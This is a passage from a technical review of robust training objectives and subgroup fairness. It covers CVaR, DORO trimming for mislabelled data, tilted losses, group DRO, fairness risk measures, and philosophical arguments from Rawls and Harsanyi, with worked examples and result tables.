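Hu and colleagues trace the trouble to the worst-case distribution's freedom to reweight each example separately. Their remedy is to put the examples into categories, such as classes or places of collection, and let only the shares of the categories change. For a chi-square ball of moderate radius $\delta$, the worst-case risk is then

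$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\;\sqrt{\sum_z p_z\,(R_z-R)^2}$$

where $R_z$ is the error rate in category $z$ and $p_z$ is that category's share. Take two classifiers with 5% errors overall. One has 5% in both of two categories, and the other has 4% in a category with 90% of the cases and 14% in the remaining category. Their CVaRs at $\alpha=0.2$ are both 25%. With categories and $\delta=1$, the first scores 5% and the second 8%.

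The experiments compared the methods using linear classifiers on eight datasets, with classes as the categories. The table gives error percentages for three of the datasets. "Shifted" means the worst case over changes in the class shares.

| Dataset | Test | ERM | Worst case over examples | Worst case over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 |
| Adult | Shifted | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
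| Letter | Ordinary | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
| Letter | Shifted | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | Ordinary | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Satimage | Shifted | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Training on the worst case over examples gave a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets. Training on the worst case over classes protected against the specified shift on most of them, though not on Satimage, but raised ordinary error by several points. This protection depends on how well the user guesses which categories will change.

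A model of the data can instead give the uncertainty set its structure. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) train a language model to generate the worst-case distribution of text within a fixed KL divergence of the real one. They point out that an uncertainty set can be so large that it contains distributions on which no model does well. Using a generator narrows the set to shifts that the generator can express. But training the two models against each other is unstable, and the researchers had to approximate the problem heavily to make it work.

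### Wrong labels fill the tail

The second objection is that a more cautious objective does more to train the model to reproduce mistakes in the data. Suppose that 1% of the training labels are wrong and that the model correctly disagrees with all of them. Those examples make up a tenth of the tail at $\alpha=0.1$, half of it at $\alpha=0.02$, and all of it at $\alpha=0.01$.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) compared CVaR and chi-square training with ERM on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The CVaR and chi-square objectives gave lower and much less stable accuracy. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. On the remaining data, the tail objectives became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM did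 slightly worse and the tail objectives did much worse.

The flipped labels are the stronger evidence, because removing the hardest fifth of a dataset would make training steadier almost regardless of why those examples were hard. In COMPAS, an example may also have a high loss because the person did not behave as their record suggested, even if the label is correct and the person is not in a neglected group. These cases cannot be told apart by their high loss alone, which is enough to cause the problem.

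DORO, which stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, discards the extreme end of the tail before averaging the rest. For the CVaR version, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch and sort the losses from worst to best.
2. Discard the worst fraction $\epsilon$.
3. Compute CVaR at tail fraction $\alpha$ on what remains, and take a gradient step on it.

With a batch of 200, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a DORO step ignores the two largest losses and averages roughly the next 20. If the loss has a finite second moment, the trained model's CVaR on clean data is within order $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the best possible, and Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. Their guarantee for the worst group is loose. It bounds that group's loss by the larger of three times the DORO risk and $3\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}/\alpha$, where $\sigma^2$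 bounds the average squared loss. At $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$ the second quantity is about $3\sigma$, so the bound is at least that large.

The DORO experiments, from 2021, used COMPAS, CelebA (recognising blond hair in photographs of faces) and CivilComments (recognising toxic online comments). The networks, ResNet18 and BERT, are old, so the results are now useful mainly for comparing objectives. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

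| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

Average accuracy on CivilComments was 92.0% for ERM, 89.1% for CVaR and 90.5% for CVaR-DORO. CVaR alone helped the worst group only on CelebA, where it cut average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. CVaR-DORO beat ERM on the worst group in all three datasets, though by only 0.3 points on COMPAS. Trimming helped the chi-square version less, and on CelebA it lowered that version's average accuracy from 83.9% to 82.2%. Trimming also made training steadier, though it still varied more than with ERM. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy from one pass through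 the data to the next was 11.5 points for CVaR, 4.0 for CVaR-DORO and 0.7 for ERM.

DORO may discard the people it should protect. CelebA's smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, and several of the experiments used $\epsilon=0.01$, so the trimmed share could contain that entire group. For Model A, $\epsilon=0.1$ removes the loss of 11 and leaves a score of 1 at every $\alpha$. This is the right result if the label was wrong, but if the case was real, the score ignores a serious failure. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked at $\epsilon=0.005$ and fell as $\epsilon$ increased further. Zhai and colleagues also chose their final models using group labels in the validation data, and they found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

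A trainer can choose $\epsilon$ with less guesswork by checking some of the high-loss examples by hand. If 30 of 100 examples drawn at random from the worst 2% have wrong labels, then $\epsilon$ should be at least about 0.006. If the wrong labels are concentrated in one group, trimming by loss alone is risky.

Holland (2023), in *Robust variance-regularized risk minimization with concomitant scaling*, proposes another way to minimize the mean plus standard deviation of the loss. He notes that the chi-square version is at least as sensitive to outliers as the mean plus standard deviation itself, and that the effect of DORO's one-sided trimming on this quantity is unknown. He replaces squared deviations with a function that is quadratic near zero and close to linear far away, and learns the scale that separates the two regions along with the model. In tests on simulated and real data, this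 method did as well as or better than CVaR and DRO, although its objective is not convex.

### Negative tilt

When outliers are the only concern, entropic risk with a negative $t$ is enough, because the weights $e^{tL}$ then shrink as the loss grows. In place of a worst-case distribution, the objective uses a best-case one:

$$\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{tL}\big]=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[L]+\frac1{|t|}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}\qquad(t<0)$$

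At $t=-2$, Model A's tenth example gets about two billionths of the weight of each of the others, and the model's score is 1.05. With squared error, an example with prediction error $r$ influences the fit in proportion to $r\,e^{-2r^2}$. This influence is largest at $r=0.5$ and almost vanishes beyond $r=2$, whereas under ERM it keeps growing with $r$.

In the study of tilted losses discussed earlier, Li and colleagues also tested $t=-2$ on two kinds of random corruption. They replaced some of the training targets with random numbers in a regression on drug compounds, and replaced labels with random ones in the CIFAR-10 photographs. "Clean data only" refers to training on just the uncorrupted examples, which is an unattainable ideal.

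| Corrupted share | Measure | ERM | Tilt, t = −2 | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Regression error | 1.87 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 40% | Regression error | 2.83 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 80% | Regression error | 4.74 | 1.68 | 1.04 |
| 20% | CIFAR-10 accuracy | 77.5% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| 40% | CIFAR-10 accuracy | 71.9% | 76.8% | 82.0% |
| 80% | CIFAR-10 accuracy | 28.4% | 45.5% | 79.2% |

Negative tilt works because random errors have no pattern for the model to fit. In synthetic tests where the corrupted points did follow a pattern, models trained with negative tilt fitted them instead of the clean points at corruption levels of 40% and 80%. The tilt favours points that are easy to fit, so it would also ignore a small minority with an unusual pattern.

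Corrupted labels are easier to handle when it is known which annotator supplied each one. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators, of whom 20 were always right and 80 labelled at random, and applied the negative tilt to each annotator's average loss. Accuracy reached 82.5%, as high as with training on the clean labels alone. Grouping losses by annotator helps because a hard photograph raises the loss of every annotator who labels it, while a careless annotator has high losses on easy photographs too.

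### Methods that do both

Group information also lets one objective pursue both aims. Li and colleagues' two-level version applies a negative tilt $\tau$ to the examples within each group, which gives a tilted loss $R_g$ for group $g$, and then a positive tilt $t$ across the groups:

$$\frac1t\log\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}\,e^{tR_g},\qquad R_g=\frac1\tau\log\Big(\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}e^{\tau L_i}\Big)$$

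where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $N$ that of the dataset. An example with a much higher loss than the rest of its group loses influence, while a group with high losses throughout gains it. They tried this with classes as groups on HIV-1 data, after cutting the rare class to one example for every 20 of the common class. The table gives accuracy in percent with clean labels and after randomly reshuffling 30% of the labels.

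| Method | Rare class, clean labels | Rare class, noisy labels | All examples, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.3 | 24.0 | 83.1 |
| CVaR | 62.1 | 25.2 | 83.4 |
| Chi-square DRO | 62.2 | 5.1 | 79.2 |
| Two-level tilt | 83.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| HAR | 81.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 |

Chi-square DRO beat ERM on the rare class by 12 points with clean labels but was 19 points worse with noisy labels. HAR, a 2021 method designed for rare classes and noisy labels together, also handled both. In a harder test, where the noise swapped the labels of similar CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and dogs, accuracy on the noisy, rare classes was 63.5% for HAR, 58.5% for the two-level tilt and 52.9% for ERM.

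More recent work has extended trimming to losses that do not split into one term per example. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, study models that predict how long patients survive. In the standard Cox loss, each patient who dies is compared with everyone still under observation at that time, so removing one patient changes the losses of others and sorting the losses no longer identifies whom to trim. They write the problem in three layers:

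$$\min_\theta\;\min_{q'}\;\max_{q}\;\mathcal{L}(q,\theta)$$

Here $q'$ may give no example more than $1/(1-\epsilon)$ times its original weight, so it can drop a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. The distribution $q$ may then give each example up to $1/\alpha$ times its weight in $q'$. For ordinary losses this reduces to trimming followed by CVaR, so CVaR-DORO is a special case. For the Cox loss, the algorithm alternates small updates of $q$, $q'$ and the model. It lowers $q'$ most for the examples whose caps on $q$ contribute most to the worst-case loss. On simulated data, training was stable where chi-square DRO was not, and on two standard survival datasets the method substantially improved results for the worst group. The user still has to choose $\epsilon$, and an unusual group of patients can still look like outliers.

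Another line of work builds the uncertainty set from distances between inputs, so it does not have to give high-loss examples more weight. A plain Wasserstein set works poorly with outliers, because a distant outlier increases the distance between the data and the clean distribution, and the radius must grow to include the clean distribution. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025), which concerns models trained across many separate devices, adds a KL term to the distance. Dropping 1% of the data then adds about 0.01 in KL divergence, however far away those points lie.

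Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas object to putting corruption inside the uncertainty set, because the set then describes errors in the future data as well as in the training data. They handle training corruption and test shift separately. For linear models with a convex loss of limited slope, using a Wasserstein set is equivalent to adding a penalty on the size of the model's weights, so protecting against shift needs no reweighting. Training then requires only certain averages of the inputs, which the algorithm estimates with a method that resists outliers.

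If an adversary replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples with arbitrary data, the method's error is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, provided the number of examples grows roughly as $d/\epsilon$ for $d$ features. Corrupting 4% of the data instead of 1% therefore doubles the error bound. This is the first method for the combined problem with both a rigorous guarantee and an efficient algorithm. However, its uncertainty set covers small movements of the inputs, so it doesn't specifically protect a small group whose share of the population grows.

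## Subgroup fairness when the groups are known

Many datasets record each person's group, such as their sex or ethnicity. A trainer can then compute each group's average loss and apply a risk measure to those averages instead of to individual losses. This reduces the problem of wrong labels, because a few of them barely change the average of a large group. But the trainer must also decide how to compare groups fairly.

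### Fairness as a small spread of group risks

Researchers define fairness between groups in several ways. Under demographic parity, a classifier must make each prediction equally often in every group. Under equalised odds, this only has to hold among people with the same true outcome. In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) instead call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss, and approximately fair if these averages vary little between groups. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, perfect fairness means that every group has the same error rate.

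Let $R_g$ be the risk (average loss) of group $g$ and $w_g$ its weight, with the weights summing to 1. If we draw a group at random, choosing group $g$ with probability $w_g$, the risk of the drawn group is a random variable. When the weights are the groups' shares of the population, the mean of this variable is the ordinary population risk. Williamson and Menon minimise that mean plus a penalty for the spread of the group risks.

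They allow only combinations that satisfy seven axioms. Four are the coherence axioms, with convexity in place of subadditivity, and a fifth is a technical condition about limits. The other two are specific to this use. Aversity penalizes inequality by requiring the score to exceed the mean whenever the group risks differ. Law invariance requires the score to depend only on how the group risks are distributed, so exchanging the risks of two equally weighted groups doesn't change it.

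The coherence axioms also have fairness interpretations. The translation axiom is included because adding a constant to every loss does not change the inequality between groups. Convexity prevents a developer from lowering the measured risk just by splitting the population into finer groups. Williamson and Menon consider positive homogeneity desirable but not essential.

They also remark, mistakenly, that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation fails the convexity axiom. It is convex because the standard deviation is the length of a vector of deviations from the mean, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. It can fail monotonicity, as it did for individual losses. By a theorem they quote from Rockafellar and Uryasev, monotonicity holds exactly when the penalty never exceeds the gap between the largest risk and the mean.

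With two equally sized groups, the standard deviation of the group risks equals the gap between the higher risk and the average, so the objective passes the test for any multiplier up to 1. With three equally sized groups, it can fail at a multiplier of 1. For example, risks of 6, 6 and 0 have a standard deviation of 2.83 but a gap of only 2.

### From the average group to the worst group

Williamson and Menon's main proposal is the CVaR of the group risks, which satisfies all seven axioms for any $\alpha$ below 1. The threshold formula turns it into a training objective:

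$$\min_{h,v}\Big\{v+\frac1\alpha\sum_g w_g\max\big(0,R_g(h)-v\big)\Big\}$$

Groups with a risk below $v$ drop out of the sum. Williamson and Menon use the opposite convention for $\alpha$, so their $\alpha = 0.9$ is a tail fraction of 0.1. Their formula for $n$ equal groups averages the $n\alpha$ largest risks, which is correct only if $\alpha$ is the tail fraction. Under their convention, it should average the $n(1-\alpha)$ largest.

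For three equal groups with risks of 1, 2 and 6, the score depends on $\alpha$ as follows:

| Tail fraction α | Weights on the risks 1, 2 and 6 | Score | Excess over the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| 1/3 or less | 0, 0, 1 | 6 | 3 |

Williamson and Menon associate the two ends of this range with theories of justice. The mean corresponds to economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer, and the maximum to philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off people do.

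The choice of group weights matters as much as $\alpha$. If a group with 90% of the population has a risk of 1 and the other 10% has a risk of 6, the mean risk is 1.5 with population weights and 3.5 with equal weights. Williamson and Menon's training objective uses equal weights, so setting $\alpha=1$ does not recover ERM unless the groups are equally large. With population weights, CVaR puts all its weight on the small group only when $\alpha$ is 0.1 or less.

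They tested the objective on a synthetic dataset with two features and on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the group. They trained linear classifiers on 100 random splits of each dataset. They measured accuracy by the average of the error rates on the two classes, and unfairness by the difference between the groups in the share of actual positives, such as high earners, that the model identified. As $\alpha$ shrank, the difference narrowed and the error rate rose. On a single split, the trade-off was about as good as that of a 2018 method that uses a fairness constraint.

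This is weak evidence for choosing CVaR in particular. The experiments used nine tail fractions from 0.1 to 0.9, but with two equally weighted groups, CVaR equals the larger of the two group risks at every tail fraction up to one half. Five of the nine settings therefore had the same objective.

Another test used a sensitive feature that has a different value for almost everyone. Each person is then a group of one, and the objective reverts to CVaR over individual examples.

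### Group DRO and its weight update

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train directly on the worst group. Their objective, group DRO, is

$$\min_h\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g R_g(h)\;=\;\min_h\;\max_g\;R_g(h)$$

where $q$ ranges over all ways of dividing a total weight of 1 among the groups. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, which is why the two sides are equal. The left side also shows what the objective protects against, namely any change in the groups' proportions, provided that each group stays the same inside. The trainer needs group labels for the training data, but the finished model does not need them.

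The threshold formula is awkward for this purpose because it applies $\max(0,\cdot)$ to a whole group's average. If a trainer estimates that average from a few examples, random error sometimes pushes it above the threshold and the maximum removes the errors in the other direction, so the result is too high on average. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight for each group and update it along with the model:

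1. Draw a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\,\times\,\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Move the model in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to its group's weight.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that updates every group's weight at once, based on the group's average loss. With the earlier risks of 1, 2 and 6, equal starting weights and $\eta=0.1$, one update changes the weights to 27%, 29% and 44%. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would bring them to 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. In real training, the model improves on the third group as that group's weight grows. At the solution,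 all groups with nonzero weight have the same loss, and no group has a higher one.

Konti and colleagues also replace each group's average loss with the worst case over a Wasserstein ball around that group's data. Plain group DRO assumes that the training examples represent each group accurately, which is least likely for the small groups it is meant to protect. Sagawa and colleagues make a simpler correction by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. This adds $0.1C$ for a group of 100 and $0.01C$ for a group of 10,000, so training gives more weight to small groups, whose loss on new cases is likely to exceed their training loss.

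Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. They update the group weights gradually instead, and prove that for convex losses the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The gradual update adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. In their tests it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, but only with strong regularisation.

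Fixed group weights chosen before training cannot generally replace the updates. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the group DRO solution is a minimiser of the weighted average loss for some fixed weights, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst loss of 1.0.

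### Many groups at once

A model can treat the sexes alike and ethnic groups alike and still do badly for women of one ethnicity. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, address this with three nested risk measures. They compute a risk for each combination of true class and group, combine the groups within each class, and then combine the classes. They prove that the result satisfies the coherence axioms whenever each layer does. Their main choice for combining risks is the mean plus upper semideviation. For two groups with shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$ and risks $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, it gives

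$$\pi\rho_1+(1-\pi)\rho_2+\kappa\,\pi(1-\pi)\,|\rho_1-\rho_2|,\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1$$

This is much milder than worst-group risk. The last term raises the weight of the worse-off group from $\pi$ to at most $\pi(2-\pi)$, which is less than double. For example, a group with 5% of the people gets at most 9.75% of the weight, however badly the model performs on it.

Dentcheva and Tian trained linear classifiers on the Adult dataset, with ethnic groups of 85%, 10% and 5%, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They divided the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.74 for an ordinary support vector machine and 0.88 for their method. It was still 0.87 when they randomly changed the recorded group of 20% of the training examples. The F-score, their measure of overall accuracy, rose from 0.78 to 0.79. When the groups were defined by sex,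 an older method that limits the covariance between predictions and group membership did equally well.

They also trained on Californian census data to predict who has public health insurance, and tested in eight states, including California. With five ethnic groups, the average ratio was 0.82 for their method and 0.75 for the support vector machine. Their method's F-score was higher than the support vector machine's in five states and two to four points lower in Florida, Georgia and Texas. Some of the gains in F-score may be unrelated to groups, because the outer layer also evens out the risks of the classes.

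Even a finished model is hard to check over many groups, and 20 yes-or-no attributes give about a million combinations. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove that detecting whether any of $G$ groups differs from the average by more than a set amount takes a number of random test cases proportional to $G$. They therefore test the CVaR of the gaps, which is the average over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of groups. This takes at most about $\sqrt G$ cases, or about a thousand for a million groups, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the gap.

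The square root comes from comparing pairs of people in the same group. For each pair, the auditor subtracts the overall average from each person's result and multiplies the two differences. The mean of this product is the square of the group's gap, so the auditor can detect gaps from pairs even when no single group has enough members in the sample to measure its own. With $G$ groups of equal size, matching pairs start to appear once the sample has about $\sqrt G$ people. If the auditor can choose whom to sample and takes two people from each selected group, the number of people needed to detect a gap of size $\epsilon$ is of order $1/\epsilon^4$ and no longer depends on $G$.

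The saving has a drawback, because CVaR can obscure a single mistreated group. Suppose one group out of 1,024 has a gap of 0.5 and the rest have none. At $\alpha=0.05$, the audit averages the gaps of the worst 51 groups and gets about 0.01, which looks harmless. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' test is suited to finding widespread disparities, while sampling a group directly is better for checking that particular group.

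### What Rawls and Harsanyi were arguing about

Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He argued that people would choose it behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own place in society. Harsanyi, who had used a similar thought experiment since 1953, argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would maximise expected utility, and therefore the average utility of everyone. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he objected that a person who always guarded against the worst case would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. In his view, the utility function already accounts for all reasonable caution.

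Rawls considered maximin reasonable under three conditions: people cannot assign probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and the alternatives include outcomes they could hardly accept. The first condition usually fails in machine learning, since a developer can count how many people belong to each group. The third may hold for a system that detects cancer, but hardly for one that recommends films. Rawls's conditions therefore support worst-group training in some applications but not others.

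*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) applies the thought experiment to algorithms, scoring a model by the expected utility of a randomly chosen, risk-averse person affected by it. In the paper's example, one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Strict equality favours the first model, and so does maximin, because 0.8 is more than 0.78. The paper's measure favours the second, which leaves one person worse off by 0.02 and the other four better off by at least 0.1. CVaR over the five people also favours the second once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.24. The paper takes the veil from Rawls, but its measure is closer to Harsanyi's because it averages utilities.

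Both philosophers were concerned with how well people's lives go, which prediction error may not measure. Suppose a bank's model is wrong about 10% of the applicants in each of two groups. In one group it refuses people who would have repaid, and in the other it lends to people who will default. The error rates are equal, so the model is perfectly fair by Williamson and Menon's definition, although all the wrongly refused applicants belong to one group. Heidari and colleagues avoid this by measuring each person's benefit, which is high when the prediction is more favourable than the true outcome and low when it is less favourable.

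The group with the highest loss may not be the least advantaged one either. Incomes vary more among high earners, so a model that predicts income with squared error could have its highest loss on a prosperous group. Minimizing the highest group loss would then mainly improve predictions for the rich. Rawls was also writing about a society's basic institutions, not individual decisions within them. Harsanyi's argument also depends on what the loss measures, since the average loss stands in for average utility only if a unit of loss harms everyone equally. So neither theory justifies a training objective until someone has shown that the loss measures harm.

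### Equal losses and levelling down

Suppose the loss does measure harm, and one model gives two groups of equal size risks of (3, 3) while another gives them (1, 3). A developer who requires equal risks has to choose (3, 3) if no other model meets the requirement. But moving from (1, 3) to (3, 3) harms the first group and does nothing for the second, a problem that political philosophers call levelling down.

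Because the objectives described above are monotone, none of them scores (3, 3) as strictly better than (1, 3). Worst-group risk is 3 for both models. CVaR over the groups is lower for (1, 3) when $\alpha$ is above one half. At $\alpha=0.75$, for instance, it is 2.33 for (1, 3) and 3 for (3, 3).

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, break the tie by considering only Pareto-efficient models. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for one. Among these, they choose the model with the smallest worst-group risk. They show that no group is better off under an equal-risk model than under this one. If the equal-risk model gives every group a risk of $c$, its worst-group risk is also $c$, so the chosen model's risk is at most $c$ for every group.

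If a law requires equal risks anyway, Martinez and colleagues suggest starting from their model and worsening the predictions for the better-off groups. The result is never worse for any group than an equal-risk model trained from scratch. They leave the decision about whether to do this to policymakers.

The case against levelling down assumes that accurate predictions for one group do not hurt another, which can be false when the groups compete. If a hiring tool recognises strong candidates reliably in one group and poorly in another, the first group may get jobs that the second would otherwise have won. Moving from (3, 3) to (1, 3) then harms the second group even though its loss stays the same. Medical diagnosis usually involves no such competition, and there is little reason to make groups equal by misdiagnosing more people.

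### Groups that are harder to predict

Pareto efficiency does not help when one group is harder to predict. Suppose the lowest achievable risk is 1.0 for group one and 3.0 for group two. Model D has risks of (2.9, 3.0) and Model E has (1.0, 3.1). Neither is better for both groups, so both can be Pareto-efficient. Minimizing worst-group risk selects D, although its risk is only 0.1 lower than E's for group two and 1.9 higher for group one.

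A natural fix is to measure each group's regret, the difference between its risk and the lowest risk it could have had. Minimax regret chooses the model that minimizes the largest regret of any group. But regret is measured in units of loss, so a group with little to gain can still do badly under this criterion.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose a ratio instead. Let $R_g(h_0)$ be the group's risk under a simple baseline, such as predicting the same average for everyone, and $R_g^*$ its lowest achievable risk. The relative improvement is

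$$\frac{R_g(h_0)-R_g(h)}{R_g(h_0)-R_g^*}$$

It is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the group's ideal model, and they maximise its lowest value over the groups. With a baseline risk of 4.0 for both groups, the criteria rank D and E as follows:

| Criterion | Model D (2.9, 3.0) | Model E (1.0, 3.1) | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the group risks | 2.95 | 2.05 | E |
| Worst-group risk | 3.0 | 3.1 | D |
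| Worst-group regret | 1.9 | 0.1 | E |
| Lowest relative improvement | 37% | 90% | E |

CVaR over the two groups also switches to E once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.53, so much of the trouble here comes from using the extreme end of the range.

Han and colleagues illustrate the difference between regret and relative improvement with census data from North Dakota, where a linear model predicts income from age. Age can reduce the loss about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret gives a relative improvement of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers, so a model that ignored age would have a lower loss for white workers. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gives both groups 57%.

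Maximizing the lowest relative improvement across groups never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the candidate models. The baseline has a relative improvement of 0 for every group, so the best model's lowest relative improvement is at least 0.

Equal percentages are not obviously fairer, though. In units where the largest possible gain is 1 for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, white workers lose 0.74 and non-white workers gain 8.2 under minimax regret. Under relative improvement, they gain 0.57 and 5.7. Non-white workers give up 2.5 units so that white workers can have 1.3 more. Someone who thinks a unit of loss matters equally in both groups could reasonably object to that exchange, while someone who thinks no group should be worse off than the baseline would accept it.

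Han and colleagues treat the choice as a bargaining problem. The groups are the players, the baseline is what they get without an agreement, and each fairness criterion corresponds to a known solution. Group DRO matches a Rawlsian solution and minimax regret an "equal loss" solution. Relative improvement matches the solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. For two groups, that is the only solution with four properties:

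- No other model is at least as good for both groups and better for one.
- The groups' names do not matter.
- Changing the units of one group's loss does not matter.
- A richer set of candidate models never harms a group, provided that the baseline and the other group's best achievable risk stay the same.

With three or more groups, no solution has all four properties, so Han and colleagues modify the last one and break ties by the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on. They don't claim that their criterion is always best. The third property is needed when the groups' losses may not be comparable, but someone who considers them comparable may prefer a criterion without it.

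Unequal difficulty is common. Han and colleagues compared the largest possible gains of two groups in 400 settings, which covered the 50 states, two ways of dividing workers (by sex and by race) and four features. The gains were within 25% of each other in only 27% of the settings and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%.

Both replies need more information than group DRO does. A trainer has to estimate each group's lowest achievable risk, which is hardest for small groups. The error bound for relative improvement is inversely proportional to the smallest possible gain of any group, so if that gain is ten times smaller, the same guarantee takes 100 times as much data. The choice of baseline can also change which model is selected. If group two's baseline risk were 3.12 instead of 4.0, Model E's relative improvement for that group would be only 17%, and the criterion would select Model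 D instead.

The lowest achievable risk also depends on the data the developer has collected. Skin lesions may be harder to classify on dark skin partly because the features or photographs are worse for those patients. Minimax regret and relative improvement use the resulting high risk as a baseline, so they count a poor result for those patients as close to the best possible. Worst-group risk still counts the result as poor, even when none of the current models can do better. Martinez and colleagues mention a 2018 proposal to collect more examples from the groups with the highest risk, which can lower that risk without making any other group's predictions worse.

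## Subgroup fairness when the groups are unknown

Group DRO and related methods require group labels during training, and these are often unavailable. A speech recogniser has no record of its users' accents. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) points out that lenders in the United States generally may not ask credit applicants about their race, religion or sex but must still lend fairly. A tail objective doesn't need group labels, because it limits the average loss of every sufficiently large group, whoever its members are.

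### One bound for every large group

Suppose that group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the data, and that this share is at least $\alpha$. The whole distribution $P$ is then a mixture of the group's distribution $P_g$ and the distribution of everyone else:

$$P=\pi_gP_g+(1-\pi_g)P_{\text{rest}}$$

The last term is never negative, so $\pi_gP_g\le P$ at every example, and therefore

$$\frac{P_g}{P}\le\frac1{\pi_g}\le\frac1\alpha$$

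This is exactly the cap that defines CVaR's uncertainty set. Moving from the whole population to the group multiplies no example's probability by more than $1/\alpha$, so the group's distribution is one of those over which CVaR takes the largest expected loss. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid g]\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)$$

and the right-hand side contains no group labels. If a trainer gets CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ down to 0.5, no group with at least a fifth of the population has an average loss above 0.5. The inequality needs no assumption that losses vary continuously, as *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes, so it also holds on a finite dataset with ties.

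The groups may overlap, and they may be groups nobody has thought of. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) adds that the guarantee extends to combinations of groups. Two separate groups of 6% each are too small to be covered individually at $\alpha=0.1$, but their pooled average loss is covered. A weaker bound holds for a single group smaller than $\alpha$. If losses are never negative, its average loss is at most $\alpha/\pi_g$ times the CVaR, which is twice the CVaR for a 5% group at $\alpha=0.1$.

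A developer can use the same inequality to audit a finished model without group data. For losses between 0 and 1, a bound in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* puts the CVaR measured on 10,000 held-out cases within 0.16 of the true value at $\alpha=0.1$, with 95% confidence. Adding 0.16 to the measured CVaR gives an upper limit on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

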